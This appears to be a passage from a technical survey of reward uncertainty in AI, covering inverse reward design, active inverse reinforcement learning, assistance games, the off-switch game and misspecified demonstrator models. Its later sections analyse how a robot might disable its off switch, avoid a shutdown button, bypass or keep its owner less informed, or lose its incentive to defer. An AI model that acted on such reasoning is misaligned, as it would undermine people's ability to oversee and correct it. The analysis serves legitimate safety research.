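| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square | A reward fitted to dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier features | A classifier's label for each square | The classifier has no label for lava and may call it a target |

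In the reward hacking condition, the two sensors always agree during training, so the designer's weights could equally well belong to either. Suppose a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. A lava square is worth −0.2 if the designer meant one sensor and 1 if the designer meant the other. If both are equally likely, its average value is 0.4, so a robot that maximised mean reward might still go there. The risk-averse robot compares worst cases, which are −0.2 for lava and 1 for a real target, so it goes to the square that both sensors identify as the target.

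The conditions with raw observations and classifier features are more realistic, because the designer has forgotten that lava exists and built no indicator for it. The proxy gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw observation condition, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of these terrains turns the proxy into weights on the 50 numbers. The posterior also includes many other weights that would have led to much the same behaviour in training but would give lava a very different value.

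Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the results in a bar chart without exact figures. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in the first two conditions, and the pattern was essentially the same with raw observations. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square as a target, and the robots using inverse reward design did worse because they had to reason about terrain that the classifier had already sorted into familiar types.

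These results support the idea, but they don't show which part of the method is responsible. The literal robot has no uncertainty, so the comparison changes both the inference and the attitude to risk. No robot used the posterior but planned for the average reward. The planner also did best in a preliminary comparison that used the features of the first two conditions, so the results in those conditions may be overstated.

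In the side effects condition, the posterior for lava is just the prior, so a much simpler robot should do about as well by keeping the designer's weights for familiar terrain and avoiding any feature absent from training. The reward hacking condition is a better argument for the full method. Each sensor reading had appeared in training and only the combination was new, so a rule that checked for new features one at a time would miss the new combination.

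### Several proxies instead of one

A designer looking for one reward that works in every environment often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment, then multiplied the likelihoods of these proxy rewards to get one posterior over the true reward.

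They tested this with 30 people on grids and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. The participants saw the ideal path in each of several environments and moved sliders until the robot reproduced it. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. On the grids, treating the single shared reward as evidence also reduced its regret, but the separate rewards still did better.

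Ratner and colleagues planned with the posterior mean, so none of this improvement came from caution. The posterior mean can be a better reward than the proxy the designer wrote. This is consistent with the theorem about mean rewards, because the theorem compares an uncertain robot with one that is certain of the same mean, not with one that is certain of the proxy.

The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant kinds of terrain, and it largely disappeared when each contained only two or all five. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Regret was highest when many rewards produced the right path in each environment and many of these worked in all of them. Designing a reward for such environments is easy, but the posterior stays wide because many rewards remain plausible.

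The participants only had to reproduce a path they could see. Real designers must also decide what the robot should do, and if they forget something that none of the environments contains, separate proxies don't help.

### Choosing among bad options

The final proxy contains information only about which behaviour is best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking program. Its user, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, the best option is a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and she stops adjusting the reward once the program chooses it. She has forgotten about overnight flights, and her proxy doesn't show how much she dislikes them.

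Their method gives her a small set of rewards to choose from, none of which needs to be good. One might lead to a $6 overnight flight and another to an $8 daytime flight. If she picks the second, the program learns that avoiding the overnight flight is worth the extra $2. A perfect designer who names the best of four rewards gives one of only four possible answers, but her choices between pairs can reveal the whole ranking, which has 24 possibilities. Small sets also make Z(w) easy to compute, because the sum runs only over the rewards on offer.

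Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight bookings and a 10-by-10 grid, both with 20 features. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the most informative set each time worked better. But a computer program gave the answers, using the same formula and β as the inference. The planner again used the posterior mean. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions can't reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, which was the original problem with lava.

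Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tried to fix this by asking the questions in batches of environments that the robot meets after deployment and using a cautious planner in the meantime. In tests on 12-by-12 grids with simulated answers, his method found the true reward after 10 to 30 answers. His version of the single-environment method came close after about 50 but never found it exactly.

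In another experiment, the robot received answers in six batches of ten, and each new batch introduced features that had been absent before. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, before the last two batches had introduced their features. The familiar features were probably enough to pick out the right reward from a fixed list of candidates, and that reward already included the correct weights for the features still to come. This makes the result less impressive, because a real designer has no such list.

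The cautious planner in this experiment almost halved the variance of the robot's return while the robot was still very uncertain about the reward. But Liampas found that such planners also earned much less reward during that period and sometimes kept the robot close to its starting point. The loss disappeared once the robot had learned the reward, but at about that point an ordinary planner became optimal too.

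### What the method depends on

Inverse reward design needs an accurate record of what the designer tested. Suppose the delivery robot wrongly believes that the training environment included the unfamiliar ground and offered the same two routes. It will then treat a proxy that sends it across that ground as evidence that the designer deliberately approved the route. If β is 1 and half of the possible proxies lead to each route, its estimate of the probability of harm falls from 10% to less than one in a trillion. Not knowing about some of the tests is less dangerous, because it makes the robot avoid ground that the designer had already checked.

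The robot's features must also distinguish new things from familiar ones. If a classifier labels lava as "target", the inference has no evidence that the terrain is new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the prior has to include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, for instance, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close. They also assume that designers make independent, random errors, which isn't true of a designer who systematically forgets the same kind of hazard.

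Finally, the robot needs a safe alternative. In Lavaland, 95% of each test map was familiar, so the robot could usually go around the lava. A car on a motorway often has no such alternative. If almost everything in an environment is slightly new, a robot that distrusts all of it has no good options. The same caution also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid as it avoids lava. They expected that the robot would have to ask the designer questions.

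## What does uncertainty add when the agent can ask, or be stopped?

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar could often do better by asking someone about it. The mean-reward theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the agent will get no further evidence about the reward. If more evidence may arrive, the spread of the posterior can change what an agent does even if it cares only about average return. Uncertainty about the reward can also give the agent a reason not to disable its off switch, although several things can remove that reason.

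### What an answer is worth

Suppose the delivery robot can ask its owner whether the unfamiliar ground is harmful. The owner always answers truthfully, but the delay reduces the return by 1. A robot that knows the truth averages 9.6, so asking has an expected return of 9.6 − 1 = 8.6, compared with 7 for the short route and 6 for the long one. A risk-neutral robot that is uncertain about the ground therefore asks, while a robot certain that the short route will return 7 has no reason to ask. Without the option to ask, both would take the short route.

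The value of information is the expected return with the answer minus the best expected return without it. Here it is 9.6 − 7 = 2.6 before subtracting the penalty for asking, which equals the expected regret of the short route. The two are always equal when the answer fully reveals the reward, because the agent can then act without regret. No question about the reward can therefore be worth more than the expected regret of the mean-reward policy.

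| Probability of harm | Best return without asking | Return if the robot asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 | 8.96 |
| 10% | 7 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 6 | 7 |
| 80% | 6 | 5.8 |

With this penalty for asking, the robot asks only if the probability of harm is between 3.8% and 75%. Outside that range, the answer is too unlikely to change its route. An unreliable answer is less valuable but can still be worth asking for. If the owner is right nine times out of ten, the answer's value falls from 2.6 to 1.98.

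### The reward as a hidden state

Researchers usually model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the whole state and acts on a belief about it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a POMDP to model a robot that takes orders from a person. The robot sees the state of the world but not the reward parameters, which stay fixed. Each order is evidence about those parameters.

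In a POMDP, an action can be worthwhile because of what the agent will learn from it. If b is the current belief, the best achievable return is

V(b) = max over a of [expected reward of a + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

where o is what the agent observes after action a, and b′ is its updated belief. For the delivery robot, the belief is the probability of harm. The best return without further questions is 10 if that probability is 0, 6 if it is 1, and 7 if it is 0.1. Asking moves the belief from 0.1 to 0 with probability 0.9 and to 1 with probability 0.1. The average belief is still 0.1, but the average return rises to 9.6. A single policy's return is a straight line when plotted against the belief, and the best of several straight lines bends upwards. Spreading the belief out can therefore raise the average but never lower it.

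Demonstrations alone may not teach an agent to gather information. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* with two doors, one hiding gold with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a reward of −100. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the right door. An imitator that doesn't know this sees the expert's choices as random, so it chooses at random too and gets an average return of −45γ, where γ is the discount factor. Listening at the doors first has a reward of −1, so the return would be 10γ − 1 if listening always revealed the tiger. With a γ of 0.9, these returns are −40.5 and 8.

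The hidden variable in this example is the tiger's location, and the reward function is the same in both cases. But the lesson also applies to asking about rewards. An expert who already knows the answer never asks, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about the penalty for asking. Vuorio and colleagues combine the rewards inferred from the demonstrations with a prior over that penalty, which the designer supplies.

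### Choosing which question to ask

Active inverse reinforcement learning applies the value of information to demonstrations. The agent chooses a state, a person shows what to do there, and the agent updates its posterior before choosing again. Calculating the value of every possible series of questions is rarely practical, so most methods use a simpler score to choose states.

A poor score for choosing questions can lead an agent to ask about things that don't matter. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In one, the first action is worth either 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1, so the first is certainly better. In the other, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise, so either could be better. An agent using an older method asks about the state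 where it is most uncertain about the demonstrator's action probabilities. With a β of 2, the method scores the first state at 1.0 and the second at 0.86, so the agent asks about the first state, where it already knows which action is better.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) bases the score on the robot's own possible mistakes. Its method, ActiveVaR, takes the optimal policy for the most probable reward and applies Brown and Niekum's bound, a value at risk for the policy's regret, from each possible starting state. The robot asks for a demonstration in the state where the bound is highest, updates the posterior and repeats this until the highest bound is below a chosen safety threshold.

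The person can also criticise a path instead of demonstrating an action. The robot follows its current policy from the riskiest state, and the person marks the good and bad stretches. On 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds to choose each path. ARC, a competing method that looks for the path that should give the most information about the reward, took 866 seconds. ActiveVaR did better than choosing at random, but ARC did better than ActiveVaR for the same number of questions. The choice between ActiveVaR and ARC therefore depends on whether computing time or human time is scarcer.

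Brown and colleagues then tried the method on a simulated three-lane road, supplying the demonstrations themselves. As they gave more demonstrations at the start, the questions moved towards rarer situations that the demonstrations hadn't covered. This test had no true reward, so it shows only that the questions were sensible.

The stopping rule has the usual weakness of value at risk. If the probability of harm on the short route is 4%, the 95% value at risk of the regret is zero, so the robot stops asking, although a risk-neutral robot would still give up 1 unit of reward for an answer.

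### A guarantee for the number of questions

Bajgar and colleagues (2025) designed their method, PAC-EIG, to provably end with a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC). Under the posterior, such a policy has regret of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In each state, the policy's action can be correct, approximately correct (a loss below ε(1 − γ)) or wrong compared with an alternative action. The agent requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about which of these holds. It doesn't request demonstrations just to learn the exact reward of something it already knows to avoid.

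The proof has three steps. If no policy meets the standard yet, there must be a state where any policy has a probability of at least δ divided by the number of states of making a substantial mistake. The demonstrator would act differently there depending on whether the policy is right, so a demonstration gives at least a minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the agent can't keep gaining that amount forever. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

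4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and h is the initial uncertainty about the classes. It is at most log(3)|S||A|(|A| − 1).

The bound is very loose. With 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In experiments on 10-by-10 grids with the same β, ε and δ, one version of the method had met the standard after 50 questions about single states, with a true regret of zero. That version gives more weight to states the policy visits often. But the proof covers the unweighted version, which did only about as well as ActiveVaR. On 8-by-8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both new methods that Bajgar and colleagues tested there.

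These results come from 16 random grids of each kind, where simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann formula and the agent knew their β. The guarantee also depends on the agent's posterior. If the posterior is wrong, the agent may stop asking because it wrongly considers its policy reliable.

Errors in computing the posterior can also lead an agent to ask less useful questions. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) let agents request up to 30 short demonstrations on random grids, choosing those expected to reveal the most about the reward. QVIRL performed almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. An agent that chooses its questions using intervals that are too narrow may never request the demonstrations that would correct its mistakes.

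They also tested QVIRL on the simulated spacecraft landing. It started with one demonstration and chose where to ask for further ten-step segments. Over ten runs, it did substantially better when it chose questions by either their expected information about the reward or the ActiveVaR score than when it chose them at random. There was no accurate reference posterior for this problem, so the comparison doesn't show how close the chosen questions came to the best possible ones.

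### Assistance games

In active inverse reinforcement learning, the designer decides when the agent asks and when it acts. An assistance game instead treats the whole interaction as a single problem, in which a person and a machine share the same payoff but only the person knows the preferences that determine it. The machine can then weigh asking a question against continuing the task, and the person can act in ways that teach the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes assistance games as generalising cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the paperclips and staples example, to cases where neither side sees everything.

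This generality makes the games hard to solve. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the person had. The assistant planned ahead using a neural network that predicted the person's actions and the reward. It outperformed standard reinforcement learning and imitation learning, and people who worked with it needed fewer actions to finish their buildings. This makes assistance games more practical than they once seemed, but building a house in Minecraft involves little conflict between the assistant's plan and the person's wish to stop it.

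### Why an uncertain robot might accept being switched off

Russell's hope that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off has a simple mathematical basis. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can act without consulting its owner, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the owner, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Only the owner knows U.

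An owner who never makes mistakes allows the action if U is positive and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the average of either, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The inequality is strict if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

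Suppose the delivery robot can only take the short route or switch itself off. Taking the route immediately is worth 7 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the owner allows the route when it is harmless and switches the robot off when it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. Waiting has the same effect as asking the owner whether the route is harmless, without any penalty for asking.

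The argument depends on the owner's decision being informative. If a lightning strike were as likely to switch the robot off when the action was good as when it was bad, waiting for it would have no advantage. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10(1 − e) − 0.1 × 20e = 9 − 11e

which exceeds 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to nursery school. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and the toddler's use of an off switch would tell it very little.

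Designers could make a robot defer more by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but it would then forgo some useful actions. If the delivery robot assigned a 50% probability to harm, it would wait for any owner who erred less than a third of the time. But it would also estimate the value of acting at −5, so whenever the owner was unavailable it would switch itself off and forgo an action whose true average value is 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a simulation that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

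### The incentive fades as the robot learns

The robot gains less by waiting as it becomes more confident that its action is good. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, waiting for an owner who never errs has an expected value 20p higher than acting. If the owner errs with probability e, waiting is better than acting only when e is below 2p/(1 + p).

| Probability of harm | Value of acting | Value of waiting, faultless owner | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
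|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Once an agent has learned all it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to let them correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when a robot's belief about U, the value of its proposed action to its owner, is a normal distribution, its incentive to defer to the owner shrinks to zero as the variance does. With a mean of 7 and an owner who never errs, the incentive falls from 1.12 to 0.01 when the standard deviation drops from 9 to 3.

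One reply is that the robot should become less obedient as it learns. If its posterior is accurate, it ignores the owner only when the order is probably a mistake, and the owner benefits on average. Milli and colleagues prove a version of this for a model in which the owner gives an order at every step and the robot can carry it out or do something else. A robot that acts on the correct posterior mean never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the owner sometimes errs. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's obedience fell until it followed only optimal orders.

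People also disagree about how much deference to demand. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to stated circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on them. The toddler's car can disobey a shutdown request and still meet a sensible standard of this kind.

But the reply assumes an accurate posterior, and people want an off switch mainly for when the robot is confidently wrong. The owner can't easily tell whether the robot is ignoring an order because it has learned a lot or because it has made a mistake.

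The robot may also have other ways to learn. Suppose it could disable the switch and then test the ground, which would reduce its reward by 0.5. That would be worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, while waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.9. The robot would therefore disable the switch even though it was still uncertain about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the owner's decision is the only source of information.

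### When the robot knows things the owner doesn't

The original game assumes that the owner knows at least as much about the action as the robot does. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant doesn't know this, but it can see which version the deletion code is written for. All four combinations of system version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

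| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. The person's best choice is to stop the assistant on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only with new code. The person then knows that any proposal involves new code, and again allows it only on version 2.0. The assistant bypasses the person half the time, although both want the same thing and the person makes no mistakes.

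Giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also found cases where letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes its best behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting.

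If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, always waiting is again among the best strategies. The same is true if the person already knows everything the assistant knows. Telling the person everything will be difficult if the assistant has far more information than a person could read. Garber and colleagues assume that waiting is free, that the interaction has one step, and that the two sides can coordinate perfectly. In their examples, bypassing the person raises the shared payoff, so it does harm only if something else in the model is wrong.

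Garber and colleagues also analyse a person who decides only from their own observations, without considering why the assistant chose to wait. Giving such a person more information can lower the average payoff, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep them less informed.

### Does the robot have to value information?

Sven Neth objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an artificial agent might not value learning. Even if it does, it may not be certain that waiting would reveal people's actual preferences. The standard result about the value of information concerns agents that maximise expected return, but many proposals for safer agents use a different criterion.

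If the owner never errs, most sensible criteria still rank waiting at least as high as the alternatives, because it is at least as good under every candidate reward. But waiting can tie with another option. A robot that looks only at its return in the worst 10% of cases considers just the harmful case, where waiting and switching itself off are both worth 0. If the owner errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth −1 in that case, so the robot switches itself off without asking, which is safe but not useful.

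The result is different if the same robot minimises its regret in the worst 10% of cases. Acting then has a regret of 20, because the ground is harmful. Switching off has a regret of 10, because the ground was probably harmless and the robot has missed the delivery. Waiting has a regret of 20e, so the robot waits as long as the owner's error rate, e, is below 50%, compared with 18% for a robot that maximises average return. Risk aversion can make a robot much more willing to defer, but the outcome again depends on what the robot counts as a loss.

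### Missing features

Milli and colleagues also studied robots whose list of possible rewards was incomplete. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two features. No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best one. If a person orders it because of a third feature that the robot can't represent, the robot will treat the order as a mistake.

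In their simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot. Designers should therefore err on the side of too many features.

Keeping the whole posterior has a disadvantage. A wrong value of β can change the actions of a robot that uses the posterior mean, but not those of a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood reward, which is the one that makes the orders most probable, with no prior. Using the maximum-likelihood reward also makes the robot at least as likely to follow the first order as using any other estimate.

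Milli and colleagues used this last property to detect missing features. Their robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it finds the reward that best explains that order alone and checks whether the order is optimal under that reward. If the robot has the right features, nearly every order should pass this check. If many fail, the robot keeps obeying from then on. The check improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

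### A wrong model can remove the incentive

Ryan Carey doubted that such checks would catch enough errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When a person chooses the good action, the robot records a choice that it predicted perfectly, so it passes the test, but it then does harm at every step.

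His main example is a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In 10% of robots, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It prefers this action for both values of θ, so no order can change its choice.

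In 5% of cases θ takes its bad value and a faulty robot loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Letting the robot shut down before the loss doesn't help, because it values carrying on at 2 or more and stopping at 0. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but its model leaves out the outcomes that would make shutdown attractive.

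Carey then adds code that forces the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person can order the safe action and stop any robot that does something else. This gives 1 with the working robots and 0 with the faulty ones, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a path on which the button doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it and the loss returns. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. Giving it exactly what it would have received by continuing stops it from resisting the order, but it still avoids the button in advance if doing so brings any benefit.

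Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem, but doesn't work out a case. Suppose the delivery robot's prior puts the probability of harm at 0.1% when it is really 10%, and the owner errs 5% of the time. The robot expects 9.97 from acting and about 9.49 from waiting, so it acts without consulting the owner. In fact, acting yields 7 on average and waiting yields 8.45. Deferring would have helped because the prior was wrong, but the robot uses that same prior to decide whether to defer.

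The causal analysis in *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning leads a system to shut down when it should. Among other things, the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the system must know what the person has observed and be able to shut itself down. This analysis counters the claim that the approach can never work, but the conditions are demanding, and a designer would have trouble confirming them for a system that might contain errors.

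Carey proposes a small shutdown module, with code simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. He thinks such a module is compatible with learning what people want. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and uncertainty about the reward can still help with that. If the owner errs 5% of the time, a delivery robot certain that the ground is harmless gains 0.5 by getting around the module, while one that gives harm a probability of 10% expects to lose 1.45 by doing so.

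## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong?

Carey's faulty robots resisted shutdown because of a programming error, but a correctly programmed robot can become just as sure of a wrong reward. Inferring rewards from behaviour requires a formula for how people choose, and people don't follow any simple formula. The Boltzmann formula allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out as demonstrations accumulate, but if the formula itself is wrong, each demonstration can push the posterior in the same wrong direction.

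### How more evidence can make an agent certain of a false reward

With rewards A and B from the first example and a β of 1, the formula predicts that a demonstrator with reward A takes a certain action 73% of the time, and one with reward B 27% of the time. Suppose the true reward is A, but out of habit the demonstrator takes the action only 40% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but B's is closer. In a typical record of ten choices, four favour A and six favour B, so the odds for B are e², or about 7 to 1. After 100 choices, they are e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1.

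The statistician Robert Berk proved a general version of this in 1966. If no candidate matches the truth, the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the actual behaviour. Here the divergence is 0.24 for A and 0.04 for B, so each choice raises the log odds for B by 0.2 on average. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2012 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior still narrows to a normal distribution around the closest candidate. But its width no longer matches the real error of the estimate, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is right.

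A designer could notice the problem by comparing predictions with the demonstrator's behaviour. B predicts 27 such actions in 100, and a record with 40 is about three standard errors above that. But Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another, so the designer has to add this check separately.

### Too much confidence from too little evidence

An agent can also be too confident in a reward that happens to be correct, as the agent was when the demonstrator repeated one choice nine times out of habit.

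A wrong β has the same effect. Each demonstration of the action multiplies the odds for A by e to the power β. If the true β is 0.5, five demonstrations give odds of about 12 to 1, but an agent that assumes a β of 2 computes odds of e¹⁰, or 22,026 to 1. The table shows how this affects the regret of copying the demonstrated action.

| | Correct odds for A | Agent's odds for A | Correct regret, worst 10% | Agent's regret, worst 10% |
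|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice repeated out of habit, ten records | 2.7 to 1 | 22,026 to 1 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Five choices, β taken as 2 instead of 0.5 | 12 to 1 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.0005 |

Risk aversion gives no protection if B is the true reward. In the second case, B should make up 75% of the worst 10%, but it makes up less than 0.05% of it. To give B substantial weight, the agent would have to focus on the worst 0.005%, where any far-fetched candidate reward could determine its choice.

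The two errors differ in the long run. Further repetitions of a habit add no evidence about the reward, but if the demonstrator keeps making fresh choices, an agent with the wrong β eventually settles on the true reward. However, it becomes confident too early. A demonstrator with reward B and a β of 0.5 takes the action that reward A favors in most of five choices 28% of the time. If the demonstrator takes that action three times out of five, an agent with the correct β gives reward A a probability of 62%, while an agent that assumes a β of 2 gives it 88%.

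One remedy is to infer β along with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do. If an agent starts by considering β values of 0.5 and 2 equally likely, five demonstrations that all favour A give odds of 81 to 1 for reward A. If 12 of 20 choices favour A, those choices are 157 times as likely under reward A with a β of 0.5 as with a β of 2. Inferring β works here only because the two candidate rewards fix the size of the reward difference, which choices alone can't separate from β.

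Inferring β makes the habit problem worse, though. Ten identical records suggest a careful demonstrator, so the agent raises its estimate of β and becomes even more confident about the reward.

Tempering the likelihood, which means raising it to a power between 0 and 1, is a more general way to reduce confidence. A power of 0.1 makes the ten repetitions count as one choice, and a power of 0.25 corrects the wrong β. But the designer needs to know roughly how much the likelihood exaggerates the evidence, and tempering doesn't help if the evidence favors the false reward. With a power of 0.1, the demonstrator who takes the better action 40% of the time still produces odds of 485 million to 1 for the false reward, but only after 1,000 choices instead of 100. QVIRL's adjustable weight on the demonstrations is a form of tempering, but its tests offer little evidence about how well it works when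 the assumed formula for the demonstrator's choices is wrong, because the demonstrators in those tests followed that formula.

### Which errors leave the best policy unchanged?

Skalse and Abate (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) determined which errors in the model of the demonstrator are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. They assume the learner finds a reward function that, according to that model, would produce exactly the observed policy. They then ask whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

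A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. With two actions, taking the better one 51% of the time is enough, however much better it is, but 40% is not. The learner can get β wrong and still rank all policies correctly, but the demonstrator must otherwise follow the formula.

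Other common models tolerate less error. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour has no guarantee if the demonstrator is even slightly imperfect. A third model assumes that the demonstrator balances reward against keeping its choices random. It preserves the ranking of policies only if the error is in the weight on randomness.

The result about β describes the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict the overconfidence in the table. Even in that limit, the learned reward can have the wrong scale, which can matter when the agent combines it with other information. Suppose the delivery robot learns from demonstrations that the short route saves 4 units, while the 10% chance of a 30-unit penalty for harmful ground comes from its prior. The short route is better by 4 − 3 = 1 on average. If the robot assumes a β twice the true value, it infers a saving of only 2, so the short route looks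 worse by 1 and the robot takes the long one.

These guarantees apply only to the environment in which the learner observed the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2022) show that no standard model of the demonstrator, even a perfect one, can guarantee the right policy after the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. This weakens the usual argument that a learned reward transfers better than a copied policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to wider classes of behavioural models.

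### Can a tiny error have a large effect?

The learner also has to know the discount factor and transition probabilities that the demonstrator used. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a small error in either can lead to a very different ranking of policies, though Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that the ranking would be similar. The paper measures the distance between two rewards from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), where 0.5 means the rewards have almost nothing in common. No error in the discount factor or transition probabilities is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the demonstrator's.

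Rewards at different times can offset each other almost exactly, so a small error in the assumed discount factor can change which option looks better. Suppose a person can take 5 now, or pay 900 now and receive 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the investment is worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the person takes the 5. At 0.91, it would be worth 10. A learner that assumes 0.91 will infer from the person's choice that they value the investment at less than 5, and will rank the two options in the wrong order for that discount factor.

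Small errors in transition probabilities can have the same effect. A gamble that wins or loses 1,000 with equal probability has an expected value of 0, but someone who puts the chance of winning at 51% would calculate it as 20.

A small change in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. When β is 1, a demonstrator takes an action 50.25% of the time if it is better than the alternative by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. Excluding very small reward functions doesn't solve this, because adding the same large bonus in every state makes a reward function larger without affecting any choice.

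This result is less alarming than it sounds because the distance measure doesn't account for the size of rewards. A reversed preference of 0.01 therefore counts as the worst possible error, even though an agent that makes this mistake once loses only 0.01. The investment example is more worrying because the learner can lose a substantial amount by trusting the inferred reward.

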